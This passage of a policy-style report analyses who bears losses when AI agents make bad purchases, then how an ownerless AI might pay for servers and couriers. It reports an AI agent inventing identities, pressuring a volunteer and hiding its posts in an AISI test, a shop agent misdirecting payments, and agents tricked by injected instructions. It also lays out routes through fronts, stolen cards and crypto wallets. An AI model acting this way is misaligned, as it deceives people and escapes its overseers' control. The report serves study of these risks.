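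Some of the evidence used in payment disputes is also poorly suited to purchases made by agents. Mekkaoui's *Chargebacks* explains that, under Visa's rules, a merchant can defeat a fraud claim by showing earlier undisputed purchases with matching details, such as the device or network address. An agent that runs on its provider's servers may use the same network address for thousands of customers.

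Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 include a section on agents. According to Chargeflow's summary, the agent provider must verify the cardholder's identity, get their consent, follow only the criteria they set, and keep the order confirmation available for at least 120 days. The rules, as quoted by TinyFish, also make the cardholder responsible for whatever the provider does, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

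This undermines the claim "my agent did it, not me", but a shopper who buys misdescribed shoes in person can dispute the charge, and Visa has added no separate dispute procedure for agents. A network's rules also cannot take away rights that federal law gives consumers. Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026) describes a tension between Visa's framework and consumer laws that assume shoppers deal directly with merchants.

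Mastercard's published rules for agents require clear user intent, secure credentials and an agent that others can verify, but Chargeflow found nothing in them about liability.

American Express went further in April 2026, when it announced Agent Purchase Protection, which would protect cardholders from charges that result from an agent's error. eCommerceNews Australia reports that American Express must have registered the agent, and the agent must have sent it the customer's authenticated intent. This could cover the $260 purchase, since the record would show a $200 limit. It is less clear whether a bad choice within the limit would count as an error. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as something the company will offer "in the future", and the company had not finished its specification for registering agents when it announced the protection.

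### Europe: proving who paid, and what they agreed to

European law relies more on checking the payer before the money moves. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), and the British rules based on it, most online payments require strong customer authentication. The payer must pass two independent checks of different kinds: something they know (such as a password), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* adds that the payer must know the amount and the payee.

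A user can satisfy this requirement by approving each purchase with a passkey. According to TinyFish, Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe that worked this way in July 2026, with more than 30 issuers and four merchants.

Authenticating the user is much harder when they are away, because the shop or the exact price may not be known when they give permission. Solicitors Journal describes several possible solutions. The user could pass the checks when setting up the agent, which would then pay with a token that reflects those checks. The user could also give the bank a list of trusted shops, where later payments would need no new check. This might work for a favourite shop, and it would keep the agent away from unfamiliar sellers, but it would also prevent the agent from finding a better price elsewhere.

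Another option is to treat the purchase as a merchant-initiated transaction, like a subscription. The customer authenticates once to set up an agreement, and the merchant makes later charges under it. Ashurst notes that setting up such an arrangement through an agent would require authentication. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that agents' purchases fit neither this category nor the ordinary one, in which the cardholder takes part at the moment of payment. A subscriber has already chosen the merchant, but a shopping agent may find one weeks after its user approved the limits.

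Authentication shows who gave an approval, but not everything it covered. In Britain, a payment is authorized if the payer consented in the way they had agreed with their payment provider. The $190 purchase probably meets that test, and the $260 one probably doesn't. Payment providers usually bear the loss on unauthorized payments unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Under PSD2, if the provider did not require strong authentication, the payer bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless they acted fraudulently. Banks that let agents skip strong authentication therefore take on more of the risk.

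EU shoppers have a simpler remedy for the wrong shoes. They can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the postage. This still depends on the seller cooperating, and this seller may ignore the request.

A new Payment Services Regulation and a third directive are to replace PSD2. EU negotiators reached a political agreement in November 2025, and Mekkaoui still described the regulation as "incoming" in September 2026. According to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough*, the new rules will treat a payment as unauthorized if a fraudster initiates or changes it. The $190 payment might count as unauthorized if a hidden instruction redirected it to a different payee, but probably not if the agent was lied to about which shoes were in stock.

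The new text also covers technology companies that support authentication without handling the money. The Fine Print (2026), a blog on financial law, reports that such a company will be liable for direct losses, up to the value of each affected payment, if it fails to support strong authentication. An agent provider that runs the approval screen could fall under this rule. It would owe up to $190 if the authentication failed, but the rule would not make it liable for an agent's bad choice when the authentication worked.

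On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, with an article on agents that make contracts for consumers. As Chargeflow describes it, users would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. Whatever the setting, the agent provider would have to disclose any payment or other conflict of interest behind a recommendation and get the user's confirmation. Consumers would keep their normal rights even with a fully autonomous agent. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

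In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority said in March 2026 that it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments" (Payment Expert, 2026). The Treasury then consulted on whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability should change for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November.

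### Paying in stablecoins

If the agent pays for the shoes in USDC from a self-held wallet, no bank can reverse the transfer. The user can ask the seller for a refund or sue, but may know the seller only by a wallet address. Circle can freeze that address, but that doesn't return the money to the user.

The law is also less settled than it is for cards. Regulation E applies to companies that hold a consumer's account, as the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain, so a company that runs a custodial wallet might have duties under it. A self-held wallet has no such company. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed an interpretation that would have extended the rule to some stablecoin accounts, but it withdrew the proposal that May. The British consultation proposes bringing some UK-issued stablecoins under payments law, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities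 for payment firms 2026*.

### A stolen key, or no mandate

If a thief steals the agent's key and uses it to buy shoes, the user has a much better case, because the user never gave the thief permission. A user who reports the theft promptly owes at most $50 under either American rule, and often owes nothing, because the card networks promise zero liability for unauthorized transactions (Davis Wright Tremaine, *The Next AI Frontier*, 2025). The loss then falls on the issuer or the merchant. In Europe, Mekkaoui explains, strong authentication generally moves liability for fraud to the issuer. In the United States, merchants often bear the loss when an online purchase skips the 3-D Secure check, as agents' purchases usually do. Whoever pays may try to recover the money from the agent provider that lost the key.

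Suppose a web page tricks an agent into revealing the user's debit card number, and a thief then uses the number. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who made it obtained the card details from the consumer by fraud, and the user can argue that deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the consumer. If the page instead tricks the agent into paying the thief, the user loses the same amount but has a weaker claim, because the payment came from software that the user had allowed to pay.

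None of these laws requires a mandate, so a user can authorize a purchase with a casual request. Without a mandate, though, it is hard to prove what the user said. Suppose the user asked the agent only to compare prices, and it bought the shoes with a card number it already had. The user gave no permission to buy, but the bank can see that the user supplied the number, and the only record of the request may be the provider's chat log.

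The table shows who would probably bear most of the loss, leaving aside any later claim against the agent provider.

| What happened | US debit card | US credit card | EU or UK payment | Stablecoins, self-held wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong shoes for $190, within the limit | The user, unless the seller misdescribed the shoes | The seller if the user's dispute succeeds; otherwise the user | The user, who can often return the shoes | The user |
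| $260, over the limit | Unsettled: the user for $260, or for $50 at most | Perhaps the user, unless the shop knew the limit | Probably the user's bank | The user |
| A thief uses a stolen agent key | The bank or the seller | The issuer or the seller | The bank or the seller | The user |
| No mandate, and a dispute about what the user said | Probably the user, if they supplied the card | Probably the user, unless the goods were at fault | Depends on what the user consented to | The user |

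### Who should pay?

Banks worry that they will have to sort out other companies' mistakes. Kelvin Chen, head of policy at the Consumer Bankers Association, warned in American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming. Banks need to be ready* that people could lose all their money and not know how to get help. He expects banks to be involved "whether we like it or not". Banks can protect themselves by restricting or forbidding the use of their cards with agents.

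Merchants object that they may lose both the money and the goods after filling an order correctly. Goodwin points out that a customer who merely dislikes what the agent chose has an incentive to report a delivery problem instead. Merchants with too many chargebacks also face penalties or can lose the ability to take cards. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that make the agent provider pay, but small ones usually can't.

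Consumer groups such as the National Consumer Law Center have long argued that banks should reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. They developed that argument for human payers, but reimbursement would also help someone whose agent was tricked.

Agent providers generally put the risk on their customers, as Link does. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a major AI company's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

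A New York enforcement attorney told a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Hill's *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (2026) reports a New York enforcer's warning that terms of service may not fully protect providers and that consumers might bring product liability claims. However, many American courts don't allow such claims for purely financial losses.

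The best argument for making providers liable is that they choose the model and can test it. Louck and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how often false claims mislead them. A provider that had to refund customers whose agents were misled would have good reason to choose a model that resists such claims. The provider could also watch for sellers that take small sums from thousands of misled agents.

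But the provider didn't write the false claim, and may have received a vague request. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight that meets every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch a connection. A customer could reasonably expect a usable ticket. But making providers refund every choice a customer regrets would encourage false complaints and push providers to ask for approval of every detail. The case for provider liability is strongest when the agent breaks a recorded limit. It is weaker when the agent makes a poor choice within the limits, where a duty to take reasonable care against known tricks seems fairer than automatic refunds.

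Existing law could apply to some agent providers. The CFPB's definition of a financial institution includes a company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. An agent provider that issues its own payment card might therefore have to investigate errors and limit consumers' losses as a bank does, though one that only enters a token from Visa probably wouldn't.

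New American legislation on this doesn't look likely soon. Chargeflow reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but also warned companies against using agents to escape blame. The same month, Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, listed liability among the unsolved problems of shopping by agent. A Senate bill announced on 1 October, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make those who build and run agents liable when the agents hack into computers, but Dickinson Wright doesn't mention bad purchases in its account of the bill.

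Goodwin expects courts, for now, to settle disputes between users and providers case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Someone who runs an open-source agent on their own computer may have no provider to sue.

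## Could an AI acting for no one use these systems?

When an agent with an owner spends wrongly, there is at least someone to complain to. An AI acting for no one would have no provider or principal. It might be a copy that escaped its developer's control, or a program that someone started and forgot. Suppose it tries to rent a server for $50 a month and pay a courier $40 to collect a parcel. A dishonest human working remotely could probably arrange both in an afternoon.

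There is little sign so far of an AI acting for no one. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI had "not yet" found evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. But ordinary criminals and agents with owners already use most of the routes an ownerless AI could take, so there is some evidence about how well each route works.

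### What AISI's tests measure

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges. AISI later built a larger set of tests for replication, described in *RepliBench*, with 20 groups of tasks such as signing up for a cloud computing account or sending a cryptocurrency payment. AISI tested seven models in 2025. The best one had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks.

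Ten attempts is a generous allowance for anything involving a bank, which would probably become suspicious after several failed applications.

Scores have risen quickly. AISI reports that on 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025. Models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install copies of themselves on other machines and keep those copies running. Newer models would probably score higher.

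AISI simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud companies where it could, so a high score doesn't show that a model could do the same in the real world. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try.

### Five routes to a server and a courier

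To pay for something, an AI may have to hold an account, prove that the payment is authorized, and be accepted by the seller. Which of these requirements apply depends on whose money and whose name it uses.

| Route | Holding an account | Proving authority | Being accepted by the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A willing principal gives a broad mandate | No barrier | No barrier within the limits | Some sellers refuse agents |
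| A principal is misled or inattentive | No barrier | A person has to approve, but may not read | Some sellers refuse agents |
| A paid person or shell company lends its name | No barrier once the front has passed the bank's checks | No barrier while the front cooperates | Little barrier if the front places the order |
| The AI uses a stolen or invented identity | A strong barrier to a new account, none to a stolen one | A strong barrier if the bank asks for a code or passkey | Fraud filters and refusals of agents |
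| The AI holds its own stablecoin wallet | No account needed | The key is enough | Few sellers accept stablecoins |

### A willing principal

An AI doesn't need an account if somebody who has one agrees to pay. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and had an AI agent called Luna run it. According to Blooloop, Luna received a corporate credit card, a phone number, an email address and a view through the security cameras, and chose the products, prices and opening hours. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and picked the staff, so it could presumably have hired a courier too.

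But Andon Labs is the tenant, and Fortune (2026) reports that it also legally employs the two full-time workers Luna chose. The company still owes the rent and the wages, even though Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs says its AI-run businesses have no human "decision-makers".

In an earlier trial, Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the AI had much less control than its instructions suggested. Anthropic told its model Claude that it owned a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. But Andon Labs restocked the machine and also played the wholesaler, without making this apparent to Claude, and Claude's email tool couldn't send real emails. The customers were Anthropic employees, who paid through the app Venmo. For a while, Claude told them to send the money to an account it had made up.

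Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the next phase, in which newer models ran shops in three cities and largely stopped losing money. Claude could compare suppliers and create payment links for customers, but it could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a human before each purchase. After a report of shoplifting, it also tried to hire an employee to guard the stock for $10 an hour, until a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone and that the offer was below California's minimum wage.

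RentAHuman, the site where agents hire people for errands, is running similar trials. In its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, it lists experiments it uses to study how agents hire workers and spend money. One is a laundromat where a company again chose to put an AI in charge.

An AI with aims of its own could exploit this arrangement if the mandate were broad enough. Suppose a company lets its agent spend $500 a month on whatever the business needs. The agent could rent a server for a copy of itself and hire a courier to make a delivery for it, all within the limit. A list of allowed payees could prevent this if the company had set one. Otherwise, someone would have to read the card statement and question the server charge.

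A dishonest employee with a company card could do at least as much as an AI agent with one, since sellers don't turn away humans. The employee risks dismissal and prosecution, though, which software does not. The company can cancel the card in both cases, but a copy of the AI already running on a prepaid server would keep running until the prepaid balance ran out.

### A misled or inattentive principal

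If the mandate is narrow, the AI could try to persuade its principal to approve more spending. An agent working on a company's website might say it needs the $50 server for the job, and a busy manager might approve it. In AISI's tests, models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. Real people may be harder to persuade, but an agent has an advantage with its own principal, who already expects it to spend money.

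Even without deception, an agent confused about who is in charge could spend one person's money on another's orders. Every payment would still appear under the name of the original account holder, who would have approved none of it. Claude showed this kind of confusion during Anthropic's trial. An employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a colleague's suggested name for the shop's AI chief executive. Claude then announced that the colleague himself had been elected to the post, and the people running the trial had to take back control.

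The account doesn't prevent this purchase. The check most likely to catch it is an approval screen that the AI can't alter, such as AP2's trusted surface. This works if the principal notices an unfamiliar seller or asks why a website needs a courier. The check is weaker if the principal has approval fatigue or if the product lets the agent write the explanation the principal reads.

Many companies don't let the person who orders something also approve the payment, which limits what a dishonest bookkeeper working from home can do. AP2 separates the two tasks in the same way. The bookkeeper can exploit years of trust, whereas an agent probably leaves a fuller record of what it asked for. The company could examine that record after the first suspicious charge and suspend the token at once.

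### A borrowed name

An AI could pay someone to act as its principal instead of deceiving one. In Karnofsky's scenario, the servers officially belong to a human ally. Such a front could be a person who opens an account in their own name, or a company that exists mainly on paper.

RentAHuman shows that people will take paid work from software. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) lists deliveries and in-person verification among the tasks on offer. It is less clear that the site can get a parcel collected. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* (2026) describes a $40 post office pickup that had attracted 30 applicants but remained undone. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing. Both accounts date from the site's early weeks or months, so the service may have become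 more reliable since.

Lending someone a name is a much more serious favour than collecting a parcel, because the person who lends it has to pass the bank's identity check and then answer for payments they may not understand. Using a shell company doesn't remove the need for such a person, since Meow, for example, checks a company's owners and signatories.

Once the front has passed the checks, no barrier remains to getting the server, and the front can order the courier as an ordinary customer. The bank might still notice later that the account's activity doesn't fit the customer it approved. The card network or agent provider could also cut off any agent the front enrols, but the front can place orders by hand without using these systems.

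Criminals already use this route. A dishonest human may have friends or relatives to call on, and can threaten a front who keeps the money. An AI would have to rely mostly on payment and persuasion, and a front who kept its money could expect the AI never to go to the police. However, if the front in an ordinary fraud talked, the police could arrest the human behind it, while a front working for an ownerless AI might be the only person they could arrest.

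The records would then lead to a real person who was responsible for lending their name but had not chosen the purchases. If people understood that risk, they might charge more to act as fronts, or refuse.

### A stolen or invented identity

An AI with no person willing to act as its front might try to invent a customer's identity. RepliBench included a simulated know-your-customer (KYC) check, and every model in the first round failed it. AISI concluded that models would have great difficulty using the traditional financial system without "human enablers", but expected their results to improve substantially as newer image generators came out. The later combined figures don't show whether that happened, because they average identity checks with other tasks or leave them out.

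AISI called its simulated check simple, so the early failures were good evidence that those models couldn't open an account at a real bank. A later success would be much weaker evidence that a model could open one, because real banks can compare an application with other records and watch how the customer uses the account.

An AI could avoid the identity check by using someone's existing account. With a stolen card number, it could fill in the server company's payment form, as human thieves do. It couldn't easily get an agentic token for the card, because the issuer can send a code to the real cardholder's phone. The payment might still go through if the server company doesn't ask for a code. If a fraud filter then flagged the payment or the cardholder noticed it, the cardholder could get the money back, and the company would probably shut down the AI's server.

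The best evidence that AI agents will use false identities without being told to comes from an incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs on seven models, which had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

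In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's volunteers, created several fake identities and used them to press one volunteer to approve the code. The volunteer refused. When someone challenged the agent publicly, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the tests within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

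The challenge was a simulation, but the project, the volunteer and the GitHub accounts were real. AISI is uncertain whether the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the technical report quoted by Willison. In some runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the test. Agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. Most of the details come from AISI, which declined interview requests from Scientific American. AISI plans an independent review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

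The agent did not try to open a bank account or pay for anything. It could invent people because GitHub let it open accounts for them, which a bank's identity check would have made much harder. It was also acting for someone, since AISI was running it. After discovering the incident, AISI informed GitHub, helped remove what the agent had left behind and contacted the people affected. Still, the incident weakens the assumption that an agent with an ordinary task and no instruction to deceive would never pose as someone else.

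One agent left instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had created. In any system of accounts, then, even an accurate record of who opened an account wouldn't show which agent was using it.

A dishonest human using a false identity has some advantages over an AI, including a real face and voice, and possibly years of experience of how banks behave. But each attempt creates evidence that could lead to the person's arrest. An AI might be able to make many more attempts, so banks have reason to limit repeated applications and not rely on the difficulty of any single one.

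### A wallet of its own

An AI that holds its own stablecoin wallet doesn't need a bank, a front or a false name. Creating a wallet and sending a payment was among the tasks that models did well in RepliBench. The x402 protocol has no field for a principal, so a seller can accept the payment without knowing whether one exists.

Bankless describes Conway Cloud, a marketplace that already rents out servers and access to AI models for stablecoins, with no account, KYC check or human registration. Its developers also publish software for an agent that has to earn the money it runs on. The agent monitors its wallet, cuts its spending when the balance is low and stops running when the balance reaches zero. *Automaton*, the software's public description, says that the most intelligent system ever built "cannot buy a $5 server", and promises an AI that can pay for its own existence "without needing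 a human". Setup still involves entering a creator's wallet address, which suggests that a person usually starts the agent and may keep an interest in it, though the address doesn't name that person.

The courier is harder to pay because RentAHuman has moved from stablecoins to cards and bank transfers, and most delivery companies want a card and a contact number. The AI could look for an individual willing to take stablecoins, but either it would have to trust a stranger to collect the parcel after being paid, or the stranger would have to trust it to pay afterwards.

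The AI also has to earn the money. At x402's average of about 30 cents a payment, the first month's $90 would take 300 sales. That is possible, but the market is small. Excluding suspicious traffic, Hodge puts x402 payments at $25.62 million over 16 months, or about $1.6 million a month for all sellers together.

A $50 server couldn't run the most capable models, which need many data-centre chips that can cost thousands of dollars a month to rent. The cheap server could instead run a small program that sends questions to a model hosted elsewhere. The AI would then depend on the company hosting the model, which could cut off access even if it had never asked for a name.

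The barrier on this route is finding sellers. Most checks come after the payment. Circle can freeze the wallet's USDC, though it may act too late, and an exchange will ask for identification if the AI tries to convert its coins into ordinary money.

This is the only one of the five routes on which having no body could be an advantage. A dishonest human can create a wallet just as easily as an AI, but usually wants to pay rent and buy food. That often means converting coins at an exchange, where they have to give a name. An AI that needs only computing power might never have to convert its coins.

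### Do the protocols make agent purchases too normal?

There are three plausible views of how the payment protocols affect an AI acting for no one. One is that they make it easier for the AI to buy things, because they make it routine for software to make purchases. A server company that blocks bots today might relax its filters once a tenth of its customers used agents, and an ownerless AI's purchases could then go unnoticed among theirs.

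This warning about card tokens and mandates is an inference that no author discussed so far has made. Those who come closest to it welcome the change, including Reppel and colleagues, who introduced x402, and the developers of Automaton, who want an AI that can buy its own server. Anthropic is more wary and notes that more intelligent and autonomous AIs may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight, but it doesn't connect this to any payment protocol.

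Some evidence suggests that software is gaining more power to carry out financial transactions. AISI examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let an agent take actions such as transferring assets, instead of only reading and analysing data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and didn't check that the tools worked. Mastercard's advice to shops not to block agents merely because they lack credentials also suggests this trend.

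The best reply is that shops can be stricter with other software once they can recognise registered agents. If agents sign their requests, a shop could admit those listed in Visa's or Mastercard's directory and put unknown software through extra checks. An ownerless AI would then gain little from the growing number of accepted agents unless it could pass for one of them. This depends on shops checking signatures and honest agents continuing to sign. Some honest agents have reason not to sign while shops such as Amazon are trying to keep them out.

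### Do credentials make someone answer for the purchase?

Supporters of tying agents to a human principal, such as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, draw the opposite conclusion. They don't test the card networks' systems, but their proposal is partly met by them. If an agent rents a server with a token, the issuer knows the cardholder, the network knows the agent provider, and either can stop further payments. If the agent uses a borrowed password instead, the records identify only the password's owner.

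In the GitHub incident, if each account had needed a credential from a verified principal, the fake people would have been harder to create, and GitHub could have traced the agent to AISI without waiting for AISI to come forward. Suspending a single credential might have stopped several accounts at once.

Critics can answer that a credential restrains only the agents that present one. The AI in this test could use the stolen card, the front or the wallet instead. If it did present a credential, the name attached might belong to a victim or to someone who had sold it for a few hundred dollars. Supporters still have a good case for the much larger number of agents that do have principals. A company whose agent rents a server without explanation can at least identify the agent and stop it, even if the agent was pursuing aims that nobody gave it.

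### Would a determined AI simply go around them?

The remaining view is that the protocols matter little, because an AI determined to get a server would use people, fraud or crypto instead. METR comes closest to this position in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, its November 2024 analysis of AI systems that replicate without an owner. It found no decisive barrier to such systems spreading on a large scale. It acknowledged that they are not legal entities, but thought they could probably get past basic identity checks with shell companies, or buy ordinary gaming chips from shops. The analysis is a chain of estimates and expert opinion about future systems, not an experiment, and it predates the protocols, so applying it to them is an inference.

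Its best argument is that an AI needs only one working route. Better card tokens don't close the others, and Conway Cloud already rents servers to buyers it hasn't identified. Many chip sellers also ask buyers few questions, and an AI could pay people to buy and install the chips.

However, every workaround adds costs and another chance of failure. A person acting as a front may keep the money, a victim may report a stolen card, and a seller that accepts stablecoins may not have the right chips. METR's conclusion is about AI systems that could overcome all of these difficulties, but in 2025 the models in AISI's tests still struggled to keep copies of themselves running. A moderately capable AI might manage only the easy routes, so closing them would be worthwhile even if a much more capable AI could find others.

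How long that remains true depends on how quickly models improve. People stopped the most serious attempts in the GitHub incident through ordinary caution, but AISI warned that the margin was narrow in several cases and that this protection depended on vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.
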